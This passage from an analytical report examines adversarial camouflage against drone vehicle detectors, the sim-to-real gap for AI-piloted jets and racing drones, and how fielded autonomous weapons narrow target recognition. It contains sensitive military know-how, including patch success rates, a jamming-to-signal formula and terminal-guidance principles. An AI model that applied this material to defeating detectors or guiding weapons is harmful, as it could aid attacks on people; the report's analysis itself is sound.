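where $\oplus$ means pasting the pattern into the picture, $N$ penalises colours that a printer cannot reproduce, and $V$ penalises abrupt changes that a distant camera would blur.

*Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection* (Woo and Lee, 2026) tested adversarial patches against YOLOv3, an older detector. An adversarial pattern pasted digitally onto car roofs cut the detector's average precision from 56% to 6%. A random pattern of the same size cut it to 20%, so much of the drop came from covering part of the roof. Strips laid around the car reduced the detector's confidence more than the roof pattern did.

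In tests with printed patterns and real cars, the order reversed, and the roof pattern was more effective than the strips. From about 40 m up, the roof pattern reduced the vehicle score to between 20% and 34% of normal, while the strips reduced it to between 43% and 75%. From 60 m, at a different site, some scores with the roof pattern stayed as high as 75% of normal. Woo and Lee's caption for these results cites an earlier study by Du and colleagues, so the measurements may not be new.

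Higher success rates come from tests on toy vehicles. *In-the-Wild Camouflage Attack on Vehicle Detectors through Controllable Image Editing* (2026) reports 100% success, but on a handful of pictures of printed models 18 cm long. *Towards Universal Physical Adversarial Attacks* (2026) covered a 1:18 model car with a pattern and reports success rates between 66% and 73% against three groups of networks. It attributes the drop from its simulation results to differences between the simulated and real scenes. *R-PGA* (2026) used a 1:24 toy. Tests on model cars can reproduce the viewing angle and the number of pixels a real vehicle would fill, but not mud, haze or the vibration of a drone.

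Patterns worn by people have a similar problem. *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Pedestrian Detection Models* (2026) ran 20 trials for each combination of distance and angle, with a maximum distance of 1.5 m.

Shrestha, Mahima and Perera (2026) provide the clearest measurements of how the effect fades, in *Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception*. They designed a 2 m roof sticker using only colours their printer could produce, and tested it in simulation. Most of their target networks were segmentation models, which label every pixel instead of drawing boxes.

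| Condition | Simulated success |
|---|---|
| SegFormer-B0, from 19–30 m, almost overhead | 69% |
| SegFormer-B0, from 30–40 m, almost overhead | 18% |
| SegFormer-B0, from 50–63 m, almost overhead | 4% |
| SegFormer-B0, within 10 degrees of vertical, all heights | 29% |
| SegFormer-B0, 30–40 degrees from vertical, all heights | 7% |
| SegFormer-B0, more than 60 degrees from vertical, all heights | 0% |
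| DeepLabv3, all views | 78% |
| SegFormer-B2, a larger relative of B0, all views | 2% |

The sticker did at most 2.6 percentage points better than a plain sticker of the same size against four ordinary detectors. When Shrestha and colleagues printed it and put it on die-cast cars, it failed in all 21 usable pairs of photographs. This doesn't rule out the 12% success rate found in simulation, because a true rate of up to 13% would produce 21 straight failures at least one time in twenty. They ask readers not to treat the result as evidence about full-size vehicles outdoors.

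In another of their tests, stickers calculated separately for each of 24 pictures succeeded every time, while a printable sticker meant to work on all vehicles succeeded in 42% of the same pictures. The deceiver therefore also has a domain-shift problem, because a pattern works much better when its maker knows the exact view and the exact network. An army that recovers a drone intact may be able to copy its network, but would still have to guess the view.

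Distance also makes fine patterns less useful for deception. They blur when a drone is searching from far away, and by the time it is close enough to see them clearly, it may already be tracking the vehicle.

Coarse patterns stay visible at longer range than fine ones. Pictures that appeared in mid-2026 show Russian trucks painted with white zebra stripes or leaf-like swirls. Newdick (2026), in *Russian Trucks Get ‘Dazzle’ Paint To Throw Off AI-Enabled Drones*, compares them with the dazzle paint that Britain introduced in 1917 to make a ship's course and range hard to judge. With the camera from the earlier example, a stripe 30 cm wide would cover about two pixels at 500 m and one at 1 km, where it would begin to merge into grey. The paint also covers the trucks' wheels and tyres, which is sensible because uncovered tyres helped the detector find camouflaged vehicles from low angles in simulations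 for *Physical Adversarial Camouflage through Gradient Calibration and Regularization* (2025).

Russia had tried something similar on its bombers, laying old tyres across their wings from about August 2023. Schuyler Moore, then chief technology officer of US Central Command, said a year later that this makes it hard for many computer vision models to identify a plane. Nobody has published a success rate for the tyres or the paint. The stripes also make a truck very easy for people to spot, and the Radionavigation Laboratory's *Machine Vision Arms Race Continues in Ukraine* (2026) says remote operators still fly the battlefield drones. Newdick adds that a drone could learn to look for the stripes, since nothing else on the battlefield looks like them.

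### Cross-checks with heat, radar and movement

Paint that confuses a daylight camera may do little to an infrared one, especially at longer wavelengths. *Thermal Topology Collapse* (2026) explains that printed textures don't carry over to a sensor that records heat, though separate attacks on infrared networks exist. Decoy makers have responded to heat sensors. Sandboxx describes Russian inflatables with built-in heat packs, and Euromaidan Press' *Forbes* (2025) mentions decoy tanks that imitate both heat and radar signatures. Each extra sensor adds another signature to fake, so a convincing decoy becomes heavier and more expensive, but still possible.

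Movement is harder to fake, because an attacker eventually has to approach the target. Reifschneider tested a check that compares the camera's label for a boat with the boat's measured movement. He took recorded tracks of harmless boats and replaced the end of each with a simulated attack. For boats labelled recreational that ran straight in at 15 to 20 knots, a limit on speed alone caught 12%, while a limit on how fast a boat closes the distance to the protected site caught 94% to 95%.

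The two checks together also flagged 4.9% of harmless boats and 12.3% of harmless recreational ones. If 1,000 pleasure boats and one attacker approach a port, the defenders get about 123 false alarms and probably one true alarm. An alarm this unreliable may justify sending a patrol boat or turning a camera, but it can't justify firing automatically.

An attacker who knows the check's limits can avoid an alarm by staying below them, but then needs at least 31 minutes to cover 6 nautical miles, compared with 9 minutes at 40 knots. A boat that loiters and turns in late can still cut the warning time to about a minute.

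### How fast each side adapts

People trying to fool a classifier can usually change their methods before it is retrained. The Marines took a day to defeat a system trained on six days of data. When Newdick wrote on 1 June 2026, the first pictures of striped trucks were only days old and already showed two patterns. Todd Humphreys, an engineer quoted in Radionavigation Laboratory's *Dazzle Camouflage Confuses AI Drones* (2026), expects any one paint scheme to have a "brief shelf life". But he thinks a classifier would need thousands of new images to catch up, after which the paint can change again.

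Neither army publishes its retraining times, but a reasonable guess is that repainting a truck takes less than a day, while collecting varied pictures, labelling them, retraining the network and updating the drones takes days to weeks. A two-minute video at 25 frames per second supplies 3,000 images, but they may all show one truck in one light. Synthetic pictures could shorten the process, since a programmer can put random stripes on a digital truck before the enemy uses them. Training on these pictures should also make the network rely more on features that paint can't change, such as the truck's length or the way it moves.

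Physical decoys seem to change more slowly. Sandboxx dates its pictures of heated Russian inflatables to January 2023. By May 2025, Russian surveillance could tell traditional inflatables from real equipment, and Britain was sending Ukraine more lifelike flat-packed models, according to Euromaidan Press' *The Times* (2025). That suggests a cycle of a year or two, although the sources don't show when the Russians first learned to spot the inflatables.

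Both sides also learn from worse information than a game's complete record. If the Czech blogger is right that the launcher in Sumy region was inflatable, the Russian forces recorded a decoy as a destroyed M270, and retraining a recogniser on that footage would teach it that the inflatable was genuine. The deceiver can get better feedback by watching how the enemy reacts. At Pokrovsk in January 2025, Maurin made a radio call pretending to be in a trench, and two minutes later a drone showed Russian soldiers coming out to check it. A decoy can serve as the same kind of test. If drones keep attacking it, their recogniser has not yet learned to distinguish it from a real target.

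## Simulator-trained agents in real aircraft and drones

An agent that could always tell a real launcher from an inflatable one might still crash its aircraft. Such agents mostly learn to fly in a simulator, where a crash does no damage, and habits that work there may fail in real flight. The *sim-to-real gap* is the set of differences between a simulator and the real world that make an agent behave differently in each.

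The gap has two parts, physics and perception. In the formula for the drone at the hedge, $T$ described how the world changes after an action, and $O$ described which observations each state produces. A simulator approximates these with $\hat T$ and $\hat O$. If $\hat T$ differs from $T$, the simulated physics is wrong, and the real aircraft might roll more slowly than the simulated one after the same command. An error in $\hat O$ means the simulated observations are wrong, so the real camera might show a smear where the simulated one showed a sharp edge.

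Researchers have tested physics and perception separately. One method is to put an agent in a real aircraft and tell it by radio where everything is, which tests the physics and mostly leaves perception out. To test perception alone, researchers record the errors of real sensors and add them to a simulator whose physics the agent has already mastered.

### From AlphaDogfight to the X-62A

In 2019 DARPA began the Air Combat Evolution (ACE) programme to develop AI that pilots could trust in a dogfight, a close-range fight between fighter aircraft. Its AlphaDogfight Trials ended on 20 August 2020, when an agent from the company Heron Systems beat a US Air Force pilot 5-0 in simulated F-16s. In the earlier rounds, eight teams flew their agents against five programs from the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory and then against each other, and the best four went on to a knockout (Host, 2020,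 *Heron Systems' AI defeats human pilot in US DARPA AlphaDogfight Trials*).

The winning Heron agent had full information about the fight, including where its opponent was. In *Rage Against the Algorithm*, Afina (2020) argued that the result did not show the technology was ready for battle, where visibility, weather and the enemy's behaviour vary. She compared the agent with a Google Health program that screened eye scans for disease. The program was over 90% accurate in the laboratory, but in use it rejected more than a fifth of the scans because their quality was too low. The Heron agent could not have had this kind of perception failure, because it received no images or radar echoes to misread.

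In December 2022, agents from four developers moved from simulated to real flight in the X-62A, a heavily modified two-seat F-16, with a safety pilot on board. According to DARPA's *ACE Program's AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* (2023), their opponents and weapons were still simulated. The computer set the opponents' positions, so the agents did not have to find them. Lieutenant Colonel Ryan Hefron, who managed ACE, said the flights ran into no major issues but differed in some ways from the simulations.

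In September 2023 the X-62A flew what DARPA's *ACE Program Achieves World First for AI in Aerospace* (2024) calls the first in-air tests of AI against a human-piloted F-16 at close range. The aircraft came within 2,000 feet (610 m) of each other at a closing speed of 1,200 miles per hour, which put them just over a second from colliding.

According to TWZ's *Next Big Challenge For AI Dogfighting Is Keeping Track Of Enemies*, the team fitted pods to both aircraft, and a data link sent the F-16's state to the X-62A, so the agent did not have to find the other jet itself. Hefron said the team had always known that perception would be a "challenge area" and had planned the link from the start. He disputed that the link amounted to feeding the agent ground truth, because the linked data was noisier than a simulator's.

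If each jet supplied half of the closing speed, a delay of a tenth of a second would put the F-16's reported position about 27 m behind its real one. That error matters, but a delayed report is much easier to handle than a missing or false one. The link kept reporting the F-16's position when the jet was behind the X-62A's tail, and it never reported a cloud as the F-16. An enemy aircraft would not carry a pod to report its position.

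Colonel James Valpiani, then head of the Air Force Test Pilot School, defended the arrangement as a way to isolate variables, which is good experimental practice. He said the team found many differences from the simulator even with what he called perfect state data. This shows that the physics part of the gap was real, but the size of the differences is not public. Valpiani also declined to say who won, citing national security, so nobody outside the programme can tell whether the 5-0 result carried over to the air.

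The X-62A needed the link because it has no sensors that give an unbroken all-round view. A fighter's nose radar covers only a cone in front of the aircraft, and in a turning fight the opponent is outside that cone much of the time. Cameras could cover the rest, but a flat image doesn't directly give the opponent's distance or closing speed. Human pilots turn their heads to keep the opponent in view, and they also lose fights when they lose sight of it.

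### The VENOM F-16s

Hefron said in 2024 that a different group of aircraft would be able to sense their surroundings. These are F-16s that the Air Force and DARPA have converted under the VENOM project (Viper Experimentation and Next-generation Operations Model). DARPA (2026) announced on 16 July 2026 that an AI agent was flying one of them at Eglin Air Force Base in Florida. The pilot in the cockpit can use a switch to hand control to the agent or take it back.

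Valpiani, by then a DARPA programme manager, told DARPA that the team had automated the controls and sensors of an ordinary F-16 without changing its original core software. That makes the modified aircraft easier to copy than the X-62A, which is one of a kind. Automated sensors could also let an agent choose where to point the radar, which matters because a sensible planner chooses what to observe as well as how to manoeuvre.

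However, DARPA reports that the agent controlled the F-16's flight, but not that it detected or followed another aircraft with the F-16's own sensors. The VENOM flights therefore extend what the X-62A showed about physics to an ordinary fighter, but so far their only contribution to perception is access to a radar.

The jets will next be used in AIR (Artificial Intelligence Reinforcements), a programme aimed at combat between several aircraft beyond visual range. Long range makes perception easier in some ways. An opponent 50 km away usually stays inside the radar's cone for longer than one circling overhead, and the agent has minutes rather than seconds to correct a mistake. But the pilot can no longer check by eye what the radar has found. Valpiani said that many hard questions remain about how combat AI will perform in the "extreme fog and friction of modern warfare".

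### Centaur in the Gripen E

In May and June 2025, an agent called Centaur, built by the German company Helsing, flew a Gripen E fighter, built by Sweden's Saab, over the Baltic Sea in mock combat beyond visual range. Helsing (2025) says that Centaur continuously processed data from the Gripen's onboard sensors, and that a safety pilot could take over at any time. Centaur cued the pilot when to fire a simulated missile at a second Gripen, which had a human crew.

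Centaur learned by self-play in a simulator. Helsing estimated that the version that flew had gained the equivalent of about 50 years of pilot experience in a few hours. Felstead (2025), in *Saab achieves a first, flying a Gripen E with Helsing's Centaur AI*, adds that Saab used a standard aircraft with its latest software and ran the agent inside the normal avionics instead of on a separate computer.

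The Gripen received information from outside sources as well as its own sensors. *Saab's Gripen Tests AI In Long-Range Air-To-Air Engagements* (TWZ, 2025) reports that an airborne early-warning aircraft, a flying radar station, supported each side with extra targeting data. A diagram in *AI on wings* (Nilsson, 2025), a presentation by Saab's head of advanced programmes, shows the same two inputs: data from the jet's own radar and avionics, and a "fused situational picture" that can come from an early-warning aircraft.

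ASDNews' *Saab Achieves AI Milestone With Gripen E* (2025) describes flights in which Saab varied the starting distance, speed and angle, and sometimes switched off the command-and-control data. If that also cut off the early-warning aircraft's tracks, Centaur was relying on the Gripen alone. TWZ gives no separate results for those runs, so it is hard to know how much the outside data mattered.

These flights went further than the X-62A's because no pod on the opponent reported its position, but the perception problem was still mild. The Gripen's radar and software probably turned the echoes into tracks before Centaur received them, so the agent did not have to learn to do this itself. The scenario involved two aircraft inside an agreed combat area, so any fighter on the radar was the enemy. Centaur never had to tell an enemy jet from an airliner or a friendly fighter, the kind of identification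 that the crew of the USS Gettysburg got wrong.

In his slides, Nilsson gives the score as "50/50…in May" and asks how the agent would do after another 150 years of training. But TWZ dates the first engagement with the crewed Gripen to 3 June, so the figure may include fights in the simulator. Even if it comes entirely from real flights, there were only three, too few to distinguish an agent that wins half its fights from one that wins a third or two thirds.

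Saab has since built its own agents. AIN's *Sweden's Saab Lifts Lid on AI Fighter Agent Development* (2026) reports that they have flown on the Gripen E in tasks such as assessing an area or judging the damage after an attack. Nilsson told journalists in October 2026 that the agents were ready for operational use and that the remaining delay, which he thought might last months or a few years, lay with the Swedish customer. The claim of readiness is Saab's judgement of its own product. If the agent has to interpret the pictures itself, damage assessment would also be a much harder test of perception than following one jet across an empty sky.

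With a new supercomputer, Saab can repeat a one-hour simulated flight a billion times in the time that 1,200 repetitions used to take. More repetitions make an agent better at the simulator's version of air combat, but they don't correct $\hat T$ or $\hat O$, and they make the agent more likely to find a quirk in the simulator. *Saab unveils its AIFPA, working with its own AI agents* (Felstead, 2026) describes a partial safeguard. Before putting an agent in an aircraft, Saab tests it in degraded conditions in the simulator and gathers evidence about how it behaves.

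### Swift and the racing champions

The best case against treating perception as the bottleneck comes from first-person-view drone racing, in which pilots steer small quadcopters through gates at 100 km/h or more while watching video from a camera on the drone. In 2022, a drone called Swift, built at the University of Zurich, raced three human champions using only its onboard sensors and computer. The course had seven square gates in a space 30 m long, 30 m wide and 8 m high (Kaufmann, Bauersfeld and colleagues, 2023, *Champion-level drone racing using deep reinforcement learning*).

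The human pilots had a week to practise. Swift then won 5 of 9 races against Alex Vanover, 4 of 7 against Thomas Bitmatta and 6 of 9 against Marvin Schaepper. It also set the fastest time, half a second ahead of the best human. Its 15 wins in 25 races show that it was at the champions' level, but not that it was better, because a drone equal to them would win at least that many about one time in five.

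Swift divides the work much as a weapon would, with one part turning sensor data into an estimate of the drone's state and another turning that estimate into commands. To estimate its position, the drone tracks features in successive camera images and combines them with measurements of its own acceleration and rotation. This estimate drifts at high speed because the images blur. To correct the drift, a neural network detects the corners of the gates, and the software compares them with a map of the course. The second part, a small neural network called the policy, receives 31 numbers: 15 for the drone's estimated position, velocity and attitude, 12 for the corners of the next gate, and 4 for its previous command.

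The policy learned in a simulator in 50 minutes. At each step its score was

$$r_t = r_t^{\text{progress}} + r_t^{\text{view}} + r_t^{\text{smooth}} - r_t^{\text{crash}}.$$

The first term rewards the drone for getting closer to the next gate, the second for keeping that gate near the centre of the camera's view, and the third for avoiding jerky commands. The last penalises a crash. Because a good view of the gate gives a better position estimate, the second term taught the drone to fly in a way that helped it perceive. This partly solves the problem of when to take another look, at least where the next gate is always the useful thing to look at.

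A policy trained like this failed on its own. To fix it, Kaufmann and colleagues measured the gap in both perception and physics. They recorded three full runs, about 50 seconds of flying in all, while a motion-capture system of external cameras measured exactly where the drone was. They calculated the perception error at every moment by comparing that record with the drone's own estimate, and the physics error by comparing the drone's real acceleration with the simulator's prediction.

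They then added both errors to the simulator:

$$\tilde s_t = s_t + \varepsilon(s_t), \qquad \tilde a_t = \hat a_t + \Delta(s_t, c_t).$$

The drone's true state is $s_t$, and $\tilde s_t$ is the faulty estimate that the policy receives. The simulator's predicted acceleration is $\hat a_t$, and $\tilde a_t$ is the corrected one, which depends on the state and the thrust command $c_t$. The same state and command usually produced the same error, so the physics correction $\Delta$ averages the errors from the five most similar moments in the recorded flights. The perception error $\varepsilon$ was more random, so the researchers used a Gaussian process, a statistical model that can generate many plausible histories of errors in which each error resembles the one a moment later.

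That resemblance matters because the policy could learn to average out noise that changes at every step, but not a position estimate that stays 20 cm too far left for a whole second. To handle an error that lasts, it has to leave more room at the gate. After further training with these corrections, the policy flew using only the drone's own sensors.

Kaufmann and colleagues also tested each part of the gap separately in simulation. They compared Swift with three other methods, including a policy trained without corrections and a controller that followed a precomputed fastest path. With perfect state information and simplified physics, every method finished the course, and the precomputed path was fastest. None of the three other methods completed a lap when the researchers added only the recorded perception errors, or when they changed only the physics.

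Either part was enough to make a racing drone fail, so neither was the only bottleneck. The comparison was somewhat unfair because only Swift had learned from real flights, so the researchers gave the other methods the same model of perception errors. Those methods then all got further round the course, but only Swift reliably finished it.

The corrections were valid only for that course, drone and lighting. Kaufmann and colleagues warn that Swift can fail if its surroundings look different from those in training, whereas human pilots cope with changes in lighting and can carry on after a crash. The method also depends on motion capture, which an army could use on a test range to correct a drone's estimate of its own position, but not to record the positions of an enemy's tanks.

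### Racing without a measured course

Later teams gave up the motion-capture system. *On Your Own* (2025) reports a stereo-camera drone that flew without one, with some loss of advantage. The drone beat professional pilots in an arena with measuring equipment, but was only "competitive" with a champion in an arena without it.

A harder test came in April 2025 at a competition in Abu Dhabi. The organisers supplied the drones, each with a single camera, and banned outside positioning aids and precise measurement of the track. Teams flew two laps through 11 gates with openings 1.5 m wide. MonoRace, a drone from Delft University of Technology, won the time trial and then the knockout tournament against human pilots. Its fastest run took 16.56 seconds. According to *An AI-racing drone beat the best humans and set a world record* (DeGeurin, 2026), no AI drone had previously beaten a human pilot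 in an international competition.

*MonoRace* (Bahnam, Ferede and colleagues, 2026) lists no finishing time for any of the three human opponents in their races against the system, and none for the system itself in the final. The system's speed is better evidence of its ability than its wins. It completed its first two heats in 17.18 and 16.59 seconds, while the best recorded heats of Killian and Yuki, two of the champions it beat, took 19.71 and 20.74 seconds.

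MonoRace dealt with the physics by *domain randomisation*. Instead of measuring the real drone precisely, the Delft team trained the policy on a large number of simulated drones that all behaved slightly differently. If $\xi$ stands for properties such as drag, motor power and the speed at which the motors respond, and $R$ for the score, the training looks for the policy with the best average:

$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}_{\xi \sim p}\,[R(\pi, \xi)].$$

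For example, the team's best estimate of the motors' response time was 25 milliseconds. If the simulated value varies by up to 50% either way, one simulated drone might respond in 13 milliseconds and another in 37. A policy that can fly all of them should also fly the real drone, as long as its response time falls within that range.

A policy trained on wide ranges has to suit sluggish drones, so it can't take full advantage of a quick one. The fastest of the team's networks trained with narrower ranges for several properties than the slower ones. The most reliable network took about 23 seconds but succeeded in 88% of 43 flights. During the fastest lap, the measured forces sometimes went outside even a 30% range, but the drone still finished.

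Bahnam and colleagues then compared their simulator's predictions with results on the track. Predicted completion times closely matched the real ones. Predicted crash rates were less accurate because the simulator did not properly represent errors in the vision-based position estimate, which occasionally caused real crashes. This is unusually direct evidence that, once randomisation had taken care of the physics, much of the remaining gap between simulation and reality came from perception.

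Swift's developers had also tried domain randomisation, but in their tests a policy trained with it failed to complete a lap under altered conditions. This may be compatible with MonoRace's result, because MonoRace relied mainly on a separate position estimator to handle perception errors. The estimator was good at rejecting bad measurements, so the policy seldom had to cope with large errors. The choice of randomisation ranges probably mattered too.

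The estimator kept working through some severe faults. A poorly placed camera cable caused interference that corrupted between 8% and 75% of the images on ten flights. The drone completed the course with half of its images corrupted. With 75% corrupted, it flew more than 25 m without a usable image and passed through one gate before hitting another. Hard turns pushed the accelerometer past its 16 g limit, which made its readings badly wrong. Afina had warned in 2020 that violent manoeuvres could damage the sensors an AI pilot depends on. MonoRace's accelerometer was overloaded rather than damaged, and the software replaced its readings with the acceleration that the motors should have produced. One network crashed in two of four flights without this correction and completed all three flights with it.

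After a crash or repair, the camera often pointed in a slightly different direction, and the team used the gates to correct for this. An error of two degrees makes a gate 10 m away appear about 35 cm to one side, nearly half the distance from the centre of the opening to its edge. The team's software drew the gates where they should appear according to the map, then adjusted its estimate of the camera angle until they overlapped as much as possible with the gates in the recorded images. On one real flight, 40 adjustments raised the average overlap from 0.64 to 0.78.

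### The 2026 rematch

Human pilots took the title back at the next championship in January 2026. Minchan Kim, a South Korean world champion, beat a drone from TII Racing, the team of Abu Dhabi's Technology Innovation Institute, in a best-of-nine final. *Human edges AI in dramatic drone racing finale in Abu Dhabi* (Dajani, 2026) describes Kim as waiting for the drone to make a mistake. DroneDJ (2026) reports that the score was four wins each when the drone clipped a gate in the last race and could not recover.

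Kaufmann and colleagues had seen the same weakness in Swift, which had no training in recovering from a crash. At five wins to four, human champions and autonomous drones are now close enough that one collision can decide a final. The drones were also very fast, with best laps of 12.032 seconds for TII Racing and 12.832 seconds for the Delft team, according to Bernama's *A2RL Drone Championship Pits Human Skill Against AI*.

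### Flying directly from camera images

Swift and MonoRace both estimate the drone's position first and then compute commands. Another approach trains one network to go directly from images to commands, so that it can learn which parts of the image matter. Three projects have moved towards this in different ways.

*Demonstrating Agile Flight from Pixels without State Estimation* (2024) trained an image-based policy in simulation and flew it on a real figure-of-eight course without further training. It completed all six trials of three laps each, as did a policy that received the drone's state. The image-based policy passed an average of 0.49 m from the gate centres, compared with 0.37 m for the state-based policy, but their lap times were about the same. The image-based policy reached 40 km/h, less than half of MonoRace's top speed.

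*Dream to Fly* (2025) flew a real drone but gave its network computer-generated images. As the drone moved, a simulator rendered the camera view from its position, and the network's commands went to the real motors. The real flight path closely matched the simulated one. Like the X-62A's data link, this setup tests the network against real flight physics but not real camera images.

*SkyDreamer* (2025) came closest to combining all of these abilities. It ran on the drone's onboard computer, used no accelerometer, and turned camera images directly into motor commands at speeds up to 21 m/s, about as fast as Swift. During training, it also learned to output estimates of the drone's position and properties, which engineers can check. It could estimate the camera's angle in flight, so it did not need retraining for each drone.

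SkyDreamer's inputs were segmentation masks, images in which software had already separated the gates from everything else, and the 2024 system also used a gate detector. The word "pixels" therefore again makes the task sound harder than it was. The masks were poor, so the network had to cope with real perception errors, but it did not have to work out from the raw image which objects mattered, a step that would be harder for a weapon than the flying.

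### Which part of the gap each case closed

| Case | Source of the agent's information | Physics | Perception |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaDogfight, 2020 | The simulator | Not tested | Not tested |
| X-62A, 2022 | Simulated opponents | Closed enough to fly a real jet | Not tested |
| X-62A, 2023 | Data link from the opponent | Closed enough for a mock dogfight, result secret | Only the noise in the link |
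| Gripen E, 2025 | Own sensors and an early-warning aircraft | Closed enough for long-range manoeuvres | Closed for one known opponent, with outside help |
| VENOM F-16, 2026 | The aircraft's systems | Closed enough to fly a converted ordinary fighter | Sensors connected, no reported tracking |
| Swift, 2022 | Camera, motion sensors and a map | Closed with measured corrections | Closed on one measured course |
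| MonoRace, 2025 | One camera, motion sensors and a map | Closed by randomisation | Closed for known gates, with some crashes |
| SkyDreamer, 2025 | Masks showing the gates | Closed at racing speed | Closed for gates that software had picked out |

In every case in the table from 2022 onwards where agents were given the location of everything around them, they flew the real aircraft. The table therefore gives little support to the idea that agents fail even with that information. Physics remains a serious engineering problem, and a dogfight with a secret result is weaker evidence than a race with published times. But two different methods have now solved the physics problem for small drones, and nothing comparable exists for recognising an unfamiliar vehicle.

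Drone racing shows that cameras on a small, fast machine can supply information good enough for expert control. MonoRace took 90 frames per second and, at top speed, moved about 31 cm between frames. Its computer fit on a drone weighing less than 1 kg. A weapon that only has to steer towards an object someone has already identified could benefit directly from the same methods.

A racing drone mainly has to work out where it is. The gates stand still, their size and shape are known, and the map lists them in order, so the drone can use each gate it detects to estimate its position more accurately. An autonomous weapon also has to identify objects that aren't on any map and that their owners may have hidden or disguised.

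Some of MonoRace's best techniques depend on this difference. Its network examined only a square of 384 by 384 pixels, less than a third of the full image, and software chose the square by predicting where the next gates would appear. The network found 36% more gate corners this way than when the whole image was shrunk, because distant gates kept their detail. A drone searching for a tank could not crop its images this way without a good estimate of the tank's location. MonoRace also rejected detections that did not fit the map. This protects a racing drone from false gates, but the same filter in a weapon would discard an unexpected vehicle, which might be the target or a civilian vehicle.

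When Swift's results appeared in 2023, Guido de Croon, who later helped to build MonoRace, named wind, changing light, less clearly defined gates and other racing drones as problems still to be solved, according to Scimex's *Swift AI system can beat professional human drone pilots*. MonoRace won its races indoors, with standard rectangular gates. The Abu Dhabi competition also included a race between four AI drones. MonoRace could not detect the other drones, and no map showed their positions. It flew into one of the slower drones while lapping them.

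## How autonomous weapons in use narrow the problem

MonoRace could race with a single camera because its designers knew that every gate would be a square frame in a known place. Weapon designers have used similar shortcuts since the 1960s. They choose targets that a simple sensor can pick out, or have a person identify the target before the weapon takes over, so the weapon does not need to recognise everything on a battlefield. *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) notes that weapons have made the final choice of target for decades, within limits that people set beforehand.

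| Method | What the weapon senses | What its users assume | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Homing on radar | Radio pulses | Only enemy radars in the area send such pulses | The radar goes silent, or another transmitter resembles it |
| Defending a zone | Position and speed, from radar | Anything fast on a collision course is an attack | A friendly aircraft flies like a missile |
| Matching the ground | Terrain heights or pictures | The ground looks as it did before, and the target has not moved | Snow, repetitive fields, an out-of-date target |
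| Following a chosen target | A small patch of video | The operator chose correctly and the patch stays in view | Smoke, obstacles, a similar object nearby |

### Radars, missiles and stored pictures

The American Shrike missile and the Israeli Harpy, a loitering munition, both attack air-defence radars. A radar has to send out strong pulses to work, so the weapon can find it with only an antenna and a description of its signals. The false-positive rate $f$ in the earlier formula for a report's reliability is then very small, because tractors and boulders do not transmit radar pulses.

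Radar crews in Vietnam learned to switch off their radars when they suspected a Shrike was coming, which left the missile with nothing to follow. The Harpy can circle for hours until the radar comes back on, but it may then attack long after anyone last checked the area.

Warships use the Phalanx, a radar-guided gun, as a last defence against missiles. Its radar measures how fast an object is moving and whether it will pass close to the ship. An object 3 km away at 300 m per second arrives in 10 seconds. It will pass about 52 m from the gun if its course is 1 degree off, and about 1 km away if its course is 20 degrees off. The gun can apply this test without data on what the object looks like, and few harmless things fly that fast straight at a warship.

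An autonomous weapon can still hit a friendly aircraft in an area where few are present. In a 1996 exercise, the Phalanx gun on the Japanese destroyer Yūgiri shot down an American A-6 aircraft that was towing a practice target. Both crew members ejected safely. Investigators blamed an officer who ordered the gun to fire before the aircraft was out of range. The gun worked as designed, but people had wrongly treated the area as clear.

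In 2003, the crew of a Patriot air-defence battery shot down a British Tornado returning from Iraq, killing both men on board, after the battery's computer classified the aircraft as a radar-homing missile. The British inquiry found that the computer's criteria for such missiles were much broader than the Iraqi threat required. Narrowing the problem to speed and course works only if the limits exclude friendly aircraft, and somebody has to choose those limits before the battle.

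Cruise missiles avoid recognising the target at all by attacking a fixed position. The Molfar Intelligence Institute's *Автономна далекобійна зброя РФ* (2026), a study of Russian autonomous weapons, traces this to DSMAC, a system that the American Tomahawk missile has used since the 1980s. A camera photographs the ground, and a computer slides that picture over a stored one until they agree. In simplified form, it looks for the shift

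$$\hat d = \arg\max_d \sum_u \tilde I(u)\,\tilde M(u+d),$$

where $\tilde I$ is the new picture, $\tilde M$ is the stored one, both adjusted for overall brightness and contrast, and $u$ runs over the pixels. If each pixel covers 1 m and the best match is 40 pixels to the east, the missile is 40 m east of where its other instruments placed it.

An overcast sky hardly affects the match because it darkens the whole picture. Snow is worse because it whitens some surfaces and leaves others dark. A row of identical fields can also produce several good matches.

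Drones now use the same idea because jamming makes satellite navigation unreliable. Euromaidan Press' *How Ukraine is integrating AI into its long range drone strike system* (2026) cites a Ukrainian ministry describing drones that compare roads, rivers and the shape of the land with satellite images. This gets a drone to the right place but doesn't identify who is there.

Some missiles recognise vehicles, though usually inside an area that a person has chosen. Britain's Brimstone uses a short-wavelength radar to look for echoes typical of armoured vehicles. Its users assume that any such vehicle in the area belongs to the enemy, which is reasonable if an enemy tank column is the only traffic. In Afghanistan that assumption was much less reliable, and Britain added a laser seeker so that a person could mark the individual target.

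Newer missiles replace such rules with trained networks. South Korea's Cheongeom anti-tank missile can lock on to a stationary target without its operator in an emergency, using software trained on more than 800,000 images. Wood and colleagues calculate that this many images would make only 3.7 to 9.25 hours of video, and question whether that is enough. The comparison is a little unfair, since 800,000 carefully chosen photographs could show far more vehicles and places than nine hours of continuous film. But it is hard to tell from the number of images alone how the missile would perform in an unfamiliar place.

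### How jamming moves perception on board

Most attack drones in Ukraine are first-person-view (FPV) quadcopters, like the ones that human champions race. Both armies try to cut the radio link between pilot and drone by transmitting noise on the same frequencies. In open air, radio power falls with the square of distance. If the operator transmits with power $P_o$ from distance $d_o$, and a jammer with power $P_j$ from distance $d_j$, the noise at the drone exceeds the signal by a factor of

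$$\frac{J}{S} = \frac{P_j}{P_o}\left(\frac{d_o}{d_j}\right)^2.$$

If a drone is 10 km from its pilot and 200 m from a truck carrying a jammer as powerful as the pilot's transmitter, the noise reaching the drone is 2,500 times as strong as the pilot's commands. Hills and trees can also block the link as the drone descends. The pilot is therefore most likely to lose control in the last few hundred metres, when small corrections matter most.

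With terminal guidance, the pilot finds a target and selects it on the screen, and the software then steers the drone into it. According to research by Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, reported by Breaking Defense (2025), the software steered the drone for the last 100 to 1,000 m.

The software does not have to know that the target is a truck. In its simplest form, it stores the patch of video that the pilot selected, and in each new image it finds the patch most like it. To turn this into steering, many guided weapons use an old rule of navigation: if an object stays at the same angle while its distance shrinks, the two will collide. The weapon turns whenever the angle $\lambda$ to the target changes, with a sideways acceleration of

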